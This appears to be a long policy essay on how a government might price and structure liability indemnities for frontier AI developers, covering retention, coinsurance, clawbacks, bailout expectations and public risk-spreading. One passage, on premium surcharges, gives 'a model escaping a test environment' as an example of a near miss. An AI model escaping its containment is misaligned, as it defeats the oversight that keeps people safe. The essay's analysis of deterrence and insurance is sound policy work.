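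Insurers often add coinsurance, the share of the loss above the retention that the insured still pays. At a rate of 10 percent, a $1 trillion loss would leave the developer owing $10 billion plus a tenth of the other $990 billion, or $109 billion. But the developer has only $50 billion, which would run out once the damage reached $410 billion, and coinsurance adds nothing beyond that point. The safety measure is therefore worth $25 million a year to the developer, the same as under liability alone, and a coinsurance rate of 20 or 50 percent would not change that.

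Loss-sharing matters much more for accidents that the developer could pay for. Suppose it also has a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $30 billion accident, and a different precaution would halve that chance. Under liability alone, the precaution saves the developer an expected $150 million a year. With the $10 billion retention and 10 percent coinsurance, the developer would pay only $12 billion of the loss, so the precaution would save it $60 million a year. If the precaution costs $100 million a year, it is worth buying under liability alone but not with the indemnity, so the indemnity makes the developer less careful. This suggests setting the retention about as high as the developer can pay.

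A developer with a $50 billion retention has no financial reason to stop the damage from growing once it passes that amount. Coinsurance of 4 percent above a $10 billion retention would keep some of the developer's money at stake up to $1 trillion, but would further weaken its incentive to prevent a $30 billion accident. Unannounced shutdown drills are probably a better way to limit a disaster that has already started.

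The developer might also insure its retention privately. If the private insurer charged a flat price, the retention would no longer encourage care. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets with Moral Hazard* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1991) analyzes markets in which customers can hold policies from several insurers. Customers who add cover take less care, which can make the extra policy unprofitable to sell. The state would need to know about any such policy and either forbid it or require its price to reflect the developer's precautions.

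### How accurate the premium has to be

Suppose the developer's whole $50 billion is at stake and the state charges a premium for the remaining $950 billion of the loss. The measure reduces the developer's own expected losses by $25 million a year, so the premium has to fall by at least $175 million a year before the developer will buy it. The measure cuts the true expected annual loss above $50 billion from $950 million to $475 million, so the premium must fall by at least 175/475, or about 37 percent, of that reduction.

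For any other measure, let *c* be its annual cost and *δ* the amount by which it lowers the annual probability of disaster. The smallest share of the reduction that the premium must pass on is:

*θ* = (*c* − *δA*) / (*δ*(*L* − *A*))

| Annual cost of a measure that halves the risk | Share the premium must pass on |
| --- | --- |
| $50 million | 5% |
| $100 million | 16% |
| $200 million | 37% |
| $400 million | 79% |
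| $500 million | 100% |

A roughly accurate premium is enough to make a developer adopt safety measures that prevent several dollars of expected loss for each dollar they cost. The premium has to be nearly exact only for measures whose benefits barely exceed their cost.

The developer will still buy the $200 million measure if the state underestimates the risk by up to a factor of 2.7. That is a demanding standard, because the highest estimate from the forecasting studies on AI implied a premium about 180 times the lowest. Errors also multiply, so if the state estimates half the true risk and credits the measure with half its true effect, the premium passes on only 25 percent of the measure's benefit and the developer skips it. The developer would still buy the measure if the state made only one of these errors.

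However, an accurate discount for taking care matters more than an accurate total premium, as Trout observes in a footnote about premiums that are too high or too low overall but still respond correctly to care. A state that couldn't agree on the total risk could offer a fixed $200 million discount for installing the measure. Officials would still need good reason to think that the measure prevents more than $200 million of expected loss a year.

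Putting the developer's own $50 billion at stake barely changes the standard, which was 40 percent when the premium was the only incentive.

*The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a reason to leave a margin for error when setting the premium. In its model, the insurer can see whether an accident happened but not how hard the customer tried to prevent it. As cover increases, the customer's effort falls, eventually to zero. When customers choose among a few distinct levels of effort, they switch abruptly from one to the next. The developer faces a choice of this kind, because it either buys the safety measure or doesn't. If the premium passed on 36 percent of the benefit instead of 38, the developer would drop the measure and its risk would double.

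### Conditions, exclusions and surcharges

The state could refuse to cover a developer that lacks the measure, but this is a threat only if the developer needs the cover. In the example, the disaster would cost the owners an expected $50 million a year without an indemnity, so they would rather go without one than pay $1 billion for it. Shavell proves more generally that an injurer that cares only about average outcomes never chooses to buy liability insurance if the possible harm exceeds its assets.

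Safety conditions therefore work best when the developer can't legally train frontier models without cover. A developer that refuses to comply then loses the whole profit from the project, and does so before anyone is hurt. But officials have to know which precautions to demand and be able to check that the developer has taken them. A developer that met every condition would also have no reason to go further unless doing so lowered its premium.

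An exclusion for reckless conduct takes effect much later. Suppose the indemnity covers the whole loss if the developer adopted the measure and none of it if the developer recklessly left the measure out. A developer that skips the measure then has a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing $50 billion, an expected cost of $50 million a year. That is twice the incentive from ordinary liability, because a compliant developer pays nothing, whereas under ordinary liability it would still face half that risk. Shavell finds the same advantage in negligence rules, which let an injurer escape liability entirely by taking proper care.

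Even so, $50 million is only a quarter of the measure's cost. If the state had a 50 percent chance of proving recklessness, the incentive would fall to $25 million. The exclusion would also add no incentive if the retention already took all of the developer's assets.

Raising premiums after incidents can do more, because near misses are more common than disasters. Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance each year of a serious near miss, such as a model escaping a test environment, and the measure halves that chance too. If each near miss adds $500 million to the premium for three years, the measure saves the developer an expected $75 million a year. To justify the measure by itself, the surcharge would have to total $4 billion per near miss. This assumes the same precautions prevent near misses and disasters, which may not be true. The surcharge also gives developers a reason to hide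 near misses, so the penalty for hiding one would have to be much larger.

| Term | When the developer loses money | Annual value of the $200 million measure to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion retention | After a disaster | $5 million |
| Retention plus 10 percent coinsurance | After a disaster, until its assets run out | $25 million |
| No cover if it recklessly skipped the measure | After a disaster, if the state proves recklessness | Up to $50 million |
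| $1.5 billion surcharge for each near miss | Over the next three years | $75 million |
| Full-price premium on losses above $50 billion | Every year | $475 million |
| Measure required before training | Before any harm | Up to the profit from the project |

### Paying the victims of a reckless developer

If the state refuses to cover a reckless developer, victims also lose compensation. In the example, they would share at most $50 billion after a $1 trillion disaster. They would lose the other $950 billion in exchange for raising the measure's value to the developer by at most $25 million a year. Among existing federal indemnities, the Energy Department's still pays victims after willful misconduct, but the one for space launches doesn't.

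The state can avoid this choice by paying victims first and pursuing the developer afterward. The victims receive the full amount whatever the developer did. If the developer was reckless, the state takes over the victims' claims and recovers what it can, so the owners lose the same $50 billion as they would under an exclusion. Shavell describes public funds that pay people injured by drivers who can't pay a court judgment. In New Jersey, auto insurers contributed to the fund.

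Even with this remedy, the state still bears $950 billion of the loss, and it might be reluctant to bankrupt a company whose models its armed forces use. The indemnity should define recklessness in advance as acts that an investigator can prove, such as hiding a failed safety test or switching off required monitoring. Otherwise the government and the developer could spend years arguing over what counted as reasonable care.

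The developer's owners might also take money out before the state can claim it. If the company pays out $20 billion in dividends, only $30 billion remains at stake, and the measure's value to the developer falls from $25 million to $15 million. The state's right to recover money after a loss, known as a clawback, should therefore cover recent dividends and transfers to related companies. The law would also have to specify whether the state or lenders are repaid first. If the state came first, lenders would have more reason to ask about safety before lending.

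### Clawbacks from shareholders and executives

A clawback from the company alone can't exceed its assets. Collecting from its shareholders too puts more money at stake, and US banking history offers a test of whether this makes companies safer. From 1817, most American banks had double liability, meaning that if a bank failed, the owner of a share with a par value (the value printed on it) of $100 could owe up to another $100. Some state-regulated banks had ordinary limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

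In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability had a 29 percent higher rate of distress. They were 20 percent more likely to close permanently and 69 percent more likely to be acquired, which was often how a failing bank disappeared. The comparison is a fairly clean test of incentives because shareholders without limited liability paid extra money only after a bank failed, so that money couldn't have kept a struggling bank open.

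The result also held when Aldunate and colleagues used nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, to account for local conditions. But the limited-liability banks didn't have more debt or less cash in 1928, so the extra risk must have come from something less visible, such as riskier loans. Depositors may also have caused some of the difference by withdrawing money because they thought these banks were riskier. Earlier results were mixed. Richard Grossman found more failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer during crises, and Kris Mitchener found no significant relationship.

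Evidence about bank managers also suggests that reducing personal liability increases risk-taking. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws reduced the personal liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by these managers borrowed more, delayed admitting losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks then lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where managers' liability had fallen the most.

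These studies support the idea that people take fewer risks when they have more to lose. They are weaker evidence about a trillion-dollar disaster, because bank failure was common in both periods and the penalties were large compared with the sums at risk. If shareholders in the example owed another $50 billion, the measure's value to them would rise from $25 million to $50 million a year, still far less than its cost.

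Shareholder liability might also not last. Lawmakers repealed double liability soon after 1933, although it seems to have worked. Many of the shareholders who had to pay had not helped run the banks and were already in financial trouble, which caused political resentment. A listed AI developer would have many small shareholders in the same position.

The state could instead recover money from the executives who make the decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, a group of economists recommended holding back a fixed amount of bankers' pay so that managers would share the losses of the bank's creditors. Aldunate and colleagues cite a 2016 study by van Bekkum in which banks took less risk when their managers held more of this deferred pay. The study shows only an association, and cautious banks may simply choose to pay this way. Paying managers in shares is not a substitute, because several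 other studies cited by Aldunate and colleagues found that bankers whose incentives matched those of limited-liability shareholders took excessive risks and hid losses.

Deferred pay also gives executives little extra reason to prevent a very rare disaster. An executive with $20 million at stake would gain only $10,000 a year, in expectation, from halving the 0.1 percent risk. If the state could also take that money from an executive who hid a failed safety test, and had a 20 percent chance of finding out, hiding the test would cost the executive $4 million in expectation. Clawbacks are therefore much more useful against concealment and broken safety conditions than against the disaster itself. Prison is another possible penalty for people who can't pay enough, but Shavell points out that it is costly for society to impose.

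### Does cover weaken care on any terms?

The first argument against indemnities is that a developer may neglect precautions the state can't see. In Shavell's model, a company that must buy full cover takes no care if the insurer can't observe how careful it is. Shavell gives the example of a power company with $200 million in assets and $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The company might not pay for better training or more frequent inspections if these didn't affect its premium. Without insurance, it would at least have its $200 million to protect. This worry once led the Soviet Union to ban liability insurance, and some Western countries had earlier prevented its sale for a time.

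Much of a frontier developer's care is hard to audit. An auditor can check whether the company ran a test, but can't easily tell whether its engineers investigated an odd result or explained it away. If a hidden precaution would halve the risk in the example, it is worth $25 million a year to the developer without indemnification but nothing under full cover, however accurately the premium reflects everything else.

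*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows that a minimum asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how much care a company takes, because the requirement doesn't reduce what the company has to lose. But it also keeps out companies whose activities would be worth the risk. In the running example, liability alone would be a sufficient deterrent only if the minimum were $400 billion, which would exclude almost every developer.

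An indemnity can weaken deterrence even more if it keeps the company alive. The example so far assumes that the owners can lose only $50 billion, but a disaster could also cost them the developer's future profits. Suppose these are worth another $450 billion. Under liability alone, the owners would lose $500 billion, so the measure would be worth $250 million a year to them and they would buy it. Now suppose the state provides an indemnity with the $10 billion retention, 10 percent coinsurance and a flat premium. The developer could survive by borrowing or issuing stock to pay its $109 billion portion of the loss. The measure would then be worth only about $55 million a year, and the developer would stop buying it.

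The fear of losing future profits doesn't always make companies more careful. In a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout summarizes, a company may take more care than is best for society when lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. When the main threat is running out of money for ordinary business reasons, the company takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

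Pollution data suggest that companies take less care when they are short of money. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 US companies that went bankrupt and found that their releases of water pollution above legal limits rose by 50 percent as bankruptcy approached. Compliance returned to its earlier level after they filed. In *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, Cohn and Deryugina (2018) found that companies had more spills when their cash flow fell, including after outside shocks to their finances. These harms are frequent and fairly small, but an AI developer that had to release its next model before its money ran out would face similar pressure. A premium that didn't reward care would add to that pressure.

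Evans and Gilpatric doubted that insurance would help much and preferred minimum asset requirements. Trout replies that raising the minimum would put more companies close to failure, and that insurers can demand precautions as well as adjust premiums. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce environmental harm.

Supporters of an indemnity can also answer that an indemnified developer should be compared with one that is already judgment-proof, as Trout argued about liability caps. The developer in the example already ignores the $950 billion of harm it could never pay for, so covering that harm can't make the developer ignore it more. A premium that reflects even a little of the risk would be an improvement.

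This reply succeeds only if the indemnity starts at the point where the owners have nothing left to lose. An indemnity that starts at $10 billion covers part of a $30 billion accident that the developer could have paid for in full. One that starts at $50 billion may still start too low if the business is worth $500 billion. The state could fix this by taking shares in the developer in return for what it pays victims, so that the existing owners would lose the whole company after a large enough disaster. Hidden precautions would then be worth as much to the owners as they are without an indemnity, and the premium would add a reason to take the visible ones. But owners would gain nothing from an indemnity on those terms, so the state would have to make it compulsory.

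## Is a priced indemnity better than an expected bailout?

The previous comparisons mostly assumed that a developer without an indemnity pays for a disaster until its money runs out. But the government might intervene anyway, and a developer that expects this already has a free guarantee. Supporters of a priced indemnity argue that charging for the guarantee would reduce an existing subsidy. This argument is fairly strong when applied to compensation for victims but weak when applied to a rescue of the developer itself.

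### Why a refusal to pay is hard to believe

Trout argues that governments can't credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or to leaving disaster victims without relief. Before a disaster, a government wants developers to expect no help, so that they take care. Afterward, refusing help can't undo the harm, so helping usually looks better. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. A developer that foresees the rescue takes less care, a problem called charity hazard.

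Even a modest chance of rescue can have this effect. The developer in question has $50 billion in assets and future profits worth another $450 billion. If a disaster would certainly ruin it, the running example's $200 million safety measure saves its owners an expected $250 million a year, so they buy it. Let *q* be the chance that the government would rescue the company and let the owners keep those future profits. The measure then saves them only $250 million − *q* × $225 million a year, and they stop buying it once *q* exceeds about 22 percent.

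Trout gives two conditions for charity hazard in AI. A disaster must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the industry must seem important enough for the government to prop it up. Trout considers the first condition met and the second increasingly likely. However, a disaster might provoke a crackdown on AI instead of a bailout.

### What an explicit promise adds

Critics reply that an explicit promise makes a rescue certain and larger, and weakens political resistance to it. Politicians would have to vote for a bailout when the developer is probably at its least popular, whereas an indemnity obliges the government to pay.

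Whether taxpayers gain depends on how much the premium brings in. Suppose that without a promise the government would pay an amount *B* with probability *q*, and that with one it would certainly pay *E*. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the annual chance of disaster without and with the promise. Taxpayers come out ahead if:

premium > *p*₁*E* − *p*₀*qB*

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the government would give victims $500 billion after the disaster. At a 0.1 percent annual risk, that relief has an expected cost of $300 million a year. An indemnity for the $950 billion in losses above the developer's assets has an expected cost of $950 million a year. It would cost the government less than the expected bailout only if the annual premium exceeded $650 million, or 68 percent of the indemnity's expected cost. If the indemnity also led the developer to drop a precaution and doubled the risk, the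 premium would have to exceed $1.6 billion.

The larger payout goes to people the disaster harmed, so it isn't a waste. But 68 percent is a high target for a public program, given that farmers pay only about 38 percent of the calculated price of their crop insurance. Charging a premium also doesn't guarantee that the government will pay no more than it promised. Congress has paid farmers emergency aid on top of subsidized insurance, and in 2023 regulators protected bank deposits far above the insured limit.

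Trout also credits the Price-Anderson Act and the terrorism program with reducing charity hazard by getting companies and insurers to take on more of the risk themselves in return for a predictable backstop. This is a real benefit, but it came from the private cover, because neither program priced its federal layer by risk. Trout notes that nuclear operators and insurers had made clear they wouldn't go ahead without government support. AI developers have already gone ahead, so the government could require them to carry private insurance without offering an indemnity in return.

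### Three kinds of rescue

People often use "bailout" for three kinds of help that affect a developer's incentives differently.

| Kind of help | Example | Effect on the developer's care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving a company from financial failure | The insurer AIG in 2008 | Weakens it, if owners or lenders keep money they would have lost |
| Compensating victims | The September 11 Victim Compensation Fund | Little, if the developer still pays all it can |
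| Responding to the emergency | The Coast Guard's work on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill | Weakens it, unless the government sends the company the bill |

Public money for victims does the least damage to incentives if it starts only after the developer has run out of money to compensate them. It does more damage if victims must give up their right to sue in return. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, a federal law gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also capped their liability for the attacks at their insurance coverage and created a victims' compensation fund, which paid about $7 billion. People who accepted money from the fund generally couldn't sue the airlines. This deal was easier to defend than the same one would be for a developer whose carelessness caused a disaster, because the airlines hadn't planned the attacks.

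A bailout can also protect a company's creditors more than its shareholders. When the government rescued AIG, it took most of the company's shares, so existing shareholders lost heavily, while lenders and trading partners got their money back. A rescue on those terms would leave an AI developer's owners with good reason to be careful, but its lenders would have less reason to ask about safety.

### How economists measure a hidden guarantee

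The best evidence on expected rescues comes from banks' borrowing costs. Lenders charge a risky company more than they charge the government, and the extra interest is called the spread. If *d* is the annual chance that the company defaults, *l* is the share of their money that lenders would lose, and *q* is the chance that the government would save them, then roughly:

spread = *d* × *l* × (1 − *q*)

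A bank with a 2 percent chance of default, whose lenders would then lose 60 percent of their money, should pay a spread of 1.2 percentage points if nobody expects a rescue. If it pays only 0.9 points, lenders are acting as if the chance of rescue were 25 percent. Real estimates also have to allow for the extra return investors demand for bearing risk.

*The End of Market Discipline?*, by Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, compares bonds of US financial companies from 1990 to 2012. Spreads rose with risk at most companies but not at the largest, which paid about 0.3 percentage points less in interest a year on average. On $1 trillion of debt, that saves $3 billion a year. The advantage grew sharply during the financial crisis, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms didn't eliminate it.

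Other economists use credit ratings, because some agencies rate a bank both with and without the government support they expect. Using this method, Ueda and Weder di Mauro estimated that the advantage for large banks around the world was about 0.6 percentage points at the end of 2007 and 0.8 points two years later. In 2014, the International Monetary Fund combined several methods and estimated the annual subsidy to the largest US banks at $15 billion to $70 billion in 2011 and 2012. That range is wide even though economists have thousands of bank bonds to study.

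The value of an expected bailout is hard to measure partly because large banks may borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having more diversified businesses and bonds that are easier to sell. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office compared banks' borrowing costs using 42 statistical models. In all of them, larger banks paid less than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, larger banks paid more from 2011 to 2013. Most also indicated that the advantage might return if credit risk rose to its crisis level. So a guarantee can seem to have disappeared when investors simply don't expect to need it.

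After adjusting for each bank's risk of insolvency, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* that market prices implied a much lower chance of bailout for the biggest US banks after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 than before. Regulators had meanwhile gained new powers to wind down a large bank and impose losses on its lenders. This is good evidence that governments can sometimes make a refusal to bail out a company believable, and it suggests an alternative to charging for the guarantee. A government could prepare to transfer a failed AI developer's models and staff to another company, so that the armed forces and other customers kept their service while the owners and lenders took the losses.

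All these studies concern banks that might run out of money, so they can't show whether a government would compensate the victims of an AI accident.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

The Deepwater Horizon disaster is a closer comparison, because a company harmed outsiders and the government led the response. An explosion on the drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal law made BP and its partners pay for the cleanup. The government could draw on a dedicated fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, and then bill the companies.

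BP largely paid for the Deepwater Horizon spill itself. The law limited its liability for economic and other damages to $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules, but BP waived the limit. It agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims, and in 2016 a court approved a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states. BP eventually put its total cost at about $65 billion. It sold assets to raise money and survived without a bailout.

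Trout concludes from a brief look at the case that government charity was quite limited, but adds that the companies still relied on public emergency services and money, even if they later paid it back. BP could also deduct much of its settlement from its taxes, though not the $5.5 billion civil penalty, so taxpayers indirectly bore part of the cost.

The spill shows that a government can recover its costs from a solvent company. A developer with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash could also pay for a $65 billion accident, though that would take half of it. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so we can learn little from the spill about one that large.

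Billing the company afterward could still work for the emergency response to an AI accident, which would probably cost far less than the damage. Washington has started to organize for such incidents. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. If a law also let agencies bill developers for their help, developers would no longer get that part of a rescue for free, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of a disaster.

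### What OpenAI and the White House said in 2025

On October 17, 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether AI companies will end up with something like the federal insurance for nuclear plants (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). Altman replied that when something becomes huge enough, the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", and gave financial crises as an example. He expected this to be true of AI because of its economic impact.

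Altman also told Cowen that he doesn't want the government "writing our insurance policies". He was predicting an unwritten guarantee and rejecting a written one, which is close to opposing a priced indemnity. The exchange also mixes two kinds of rescue, since Cowen asked about insuring a technology that frightens people and Altman answered with examples of financial failure.

The November argument was only about finance. On November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, then withdrew the remark, saying she had worded it badly. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad business decisions.

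David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*). Albergotti agreed that no technology company is too big to fail, because a failed company's talented staff can go elsewhere. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in the same article, thought a backstop was less absurd than it sounded if the government believed it had to beat China in AI.

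Sacks's argument works best if one developer fails alone. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, because so many companies have made deals with it and investors would lose confidence. But he doubts that a bailout was ever likely. OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers the government rescued in 2008 and 2009, other companies could use its data centers, and AI is unpopular with voters. A crash would also make AI look less important to national strategy.

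That last reason might not apply after an accident. If a model caused a catastrophe, officials could conclude that the technology was more powerful than they had thought and become less willing to lose a leading developer.

Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits mainly from the impression that the government would rescue it, because that impression reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing support. Friar's remark damaged it by forcing the administration to say no. On this account, publicly discussing a guarantee can make one less likely. But an indemnity would be a legal commitment, so the episode doesn't remove the worry that an explicit promise makes rescue more likely.

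A government may bail out a company even after denying that it would. For years, securities issued by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stated that the United States did not guarantee them. Investors still lent to the companies at low interest rates, and from 2008 the Treasury put about $190 billion into the companies.

### The proposed federal stake in OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, and Altman suggested that other AI companies do the same. He said the aim was to give Americans a share of AI's future gains. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby says he thinks OpenAI made the offer because it is short of money and wants to show investors that the government is on its side before it sells shares to the public. His cohost, Rebecca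 Patterson, was more skeptical that the stake was a backstop, pointing out that OpenAI had plenty of access to capital.

Mallaby's main evidence is Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a stake of about 10 percent in 2025. The commerce secretary then urged other technology companies to buy Intel's chips, and its share price had risen by almost 400 percent by the time of the podcast. That suggests government ownership can help a company win customers. It doesn't show that investors expect the government to save Intel, let alone that it would pay for harm Intel caused.

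A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be a poor substitute for a premium, because its value would depend on the company's profits rather than its safety. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, a large sum compared with the premiums in the running example. But if skipping a precaution made OpenAI more profitable, the government's shares would rise in value too.

The stake could also make a rescue more likely, because part ownership would make it harder for officials to treat the company like any other, particularly if the shares belonged to millions of citizens. The direct financial motive would be small, since the government would not spend $950 billion to protect $50 billion of shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's rival plan would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and give the government votes and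 board seats. Either plan would need a separate rule on who pays after a disaster.

### A free shield and a priced indemnity

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI developers were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress shouldn't give them a "blank check", FedScoop reported. A week later, according to Pringle, he accused them of asking for a "liability shield" while warning that they might destroy the world.

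Their actual requests varied by company. Days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), a plan to slow the development of more capable models. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. FedScoop quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This appears to mean protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. That protection would not stop the victims of an AI accident from suing.

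Amodei followed this in November with five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

OpenAI had supported a state bill much closer to what Bessent described. Under Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the synopsis, it could also qualify by following the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

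Munis (2026) explains in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the Illinois bill's liability exemption would cover death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer could therefore be liable for $900 million of property damage but not for $2 billion. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". The bill went back to the Senate's assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

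Bessent's accusation therefore fits OpenAI's position in Illinois better than Anthropic's request in September. Neither company offered to pay for protection. The table shows how much difference payment makes in the running example, assuming the developer was negligent but not reckless.

| Arrangement | What victims receive after a $1 trillion disaster | What the developer pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
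| Liability with no public help | $50 billion | $50 billion after the disaster |
| Free shield like the Illinois bill | Nothing from the developer | Nothing |
| Liability with possible public relief | $50 billion plus whatever the government decides | $50 billion after the disaster |
| Priced indemnity above $50 billion | $1 trillion | About $950 million a year, and $50 billion after the disaster |

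Bessent's objection applies to the free shield but not to the priced indemnity, which leaves the developer's assets at stake.

Refusing to protect a developer from liability also doesn't ensure that it will pay. The White House task force warned in October that companies must remedy "any and all harm" from incidents, as Eastland reported, but the law on who is liable remains unsettled.

### How to tell whether investors expect a rescue

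Economists could apply the methods used for banks to AI developers and to the companies that borrow money to build their data centers. A spread that barely rises when a company becomes riskier, as Acharya and colleagues found for the largest financial companies, would suggest that lenders expect a bailout. Low interest rates alone wouldn't be enough, since lenders might simply expect the business to succeed. A credit rating that explicitly included government support would be more direct evidence than either.

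Another test is whether borrowing costs for OpenAI's data centers rose, relative to those for similar projects unconnected to AI, after Altman and Sacks ruled out a rescue in November 2025. They should have risen if lenders had been counting on one. News of a federal stake would be harder to interpret, because spreads might fall if investors expected either a bailout or more government contracts.

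These tests would mostly detect expected rescues from ordinary business failure. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent annual chance of running out of money, and its lenders would then lose 60 percent of what they are owed. A guaranteed rescue would cut the spread by 3 percentage points, which should be easy to see. If the annual chance of a ruinous AI disaster is 0.1 percent, a guaranteed rescue from such a disaster would cut the spread by only 0.06 points, too little to distinguish reliably from daily market changes.

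Compensation for victims might not affect a developer's borrowing costs. If the government paid victims only after the developer had used up its assets, the developer's lenders would lose as much as they would without the compensation. To estimate how likely such compensation is, the government would have to look at how often Congress has paid victims after past disasters, and how much it gave them when the responsible company could not pay.

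## Can the state afford the promise?

The government has to find the money whether it promises in advance to pay or helps victims afterward. The United States could probably borrow enough for a $1 trillion disaster. A $10 trillion disaster would be much harder to pay for, partly because it would damage the economy that the government taxes. Premiums would cover only a small part of the cost of either disaster.

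### How a government spreads a loss

An insurer can pay only what it holds plus what its reinsurers owe it. A government can tax people who never bought a policy, and it can borrow against taxes it will collect decades later. Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion. If the loss fell on a million households, each would lose $1 million. If it were divided among all of the roughly 135 million US households, each would lose about $7,400. If the government borrowed the money at 5 percent interest and repaid it over 30 years, the average household would pay about $480 a year.

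In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that spreading a risk this widely makes it nearly free to bear. Consider a family with an even chance of losing $10,000. It loses $5,000 on average, but it might pay $5,500 to escape the gamble, and the extra $500 is the cost of bearing the risk. Now divide the gamble among 10,000 families, so that each has an even chance of losing $1. The cost of bearing a risk shrinks roughly with the square of the stake, so all 10,000 families together would pay only about 5 cents extra. If *n* taxpayers share a loss equally, the total cost of bearing the risk is about:

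*aσ*² / (2*n*)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the loss and *a* measures how much each taxpayer dislikes risk. With millions of taxpayers the result is close to zero. Arrow and Lind concluded that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments", as quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*. On this view, a state that indemnifies AI developers needs to charge them only the expected loss.

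*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) lists the conditions under which the theorem holds. The government must collect all the gains and pay all the losses, then pass them on through taxes. The loss must be independent of what each taxpayer would otherwise earn. And each person's share must shrink toward zero as the population grows.

### Losses that strike a weak economy

An AI catastrophe could easily violate the last two conditions. A pandemic harms more people in a larger population, so extra taxpayers bring extra victims and nobody's share shrinks. A disaster that causes a recession also isn't independent of taxpayers' incomes. If *Y* is a typical taxpayer's income and *Z* is the total loss, the cost of bearing the risk becomes:

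*aσ*² / (2*n*) − *a* Cov(*Y*, *Z*)

The covariance is negative when large losses come at times of low income, so the second term raises the cost. That term doesn't contain *n*, so adding taxpayers doesn't reduce it.

Lucas and Phaup (2009) write in *The Cost of Risk to the Government and Its Implications* that Arrow and Lind knew their result depended on independence but thought the assumption reasonable for many public investments. It is probably reasonable for a $10 billion AI accident, which would barely affect national income, but much less so for a loss of several trillion dollars. Foldes and Rees add that taxes alone can create dependence, because each person's share of an income tax increase depends on their income. They think Arrow and Lind's theorem applies only in very limited circumstances.

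The government's ability to borrow cheaply doesn't solve this problem. Lucas and Phaup imagine the government borrowing $100 at 5 percent to buy stock that returns 20 percent in a boom and loses 2 percent in a recession. Taxpayers gain $15 in the boom but owe $7 in the recession, so they bear the same risk as someone who bought the stock with borrowed money. An AI indemnity exposes taxpayers to a more extreme version of this risk, because the government collects small premiums in most years but owes an enormous amount in a terrible one.

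If a flood hits everyone equally, private insurance can't help, because nobody has been spared and so people gain nothing by insuring one another. Shavell's *A General Rationale for a Governmental Role* shows that a government can still help by spending less on public goods and giving the money to people who have lost income. For example, delaying $100 billion of new highways might be worthwhile if the money fed families after a pandemic. This makes the loss easier to bear, though people still go without the highways. The model leaves out moral hazard.

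### A $50 billion reserve

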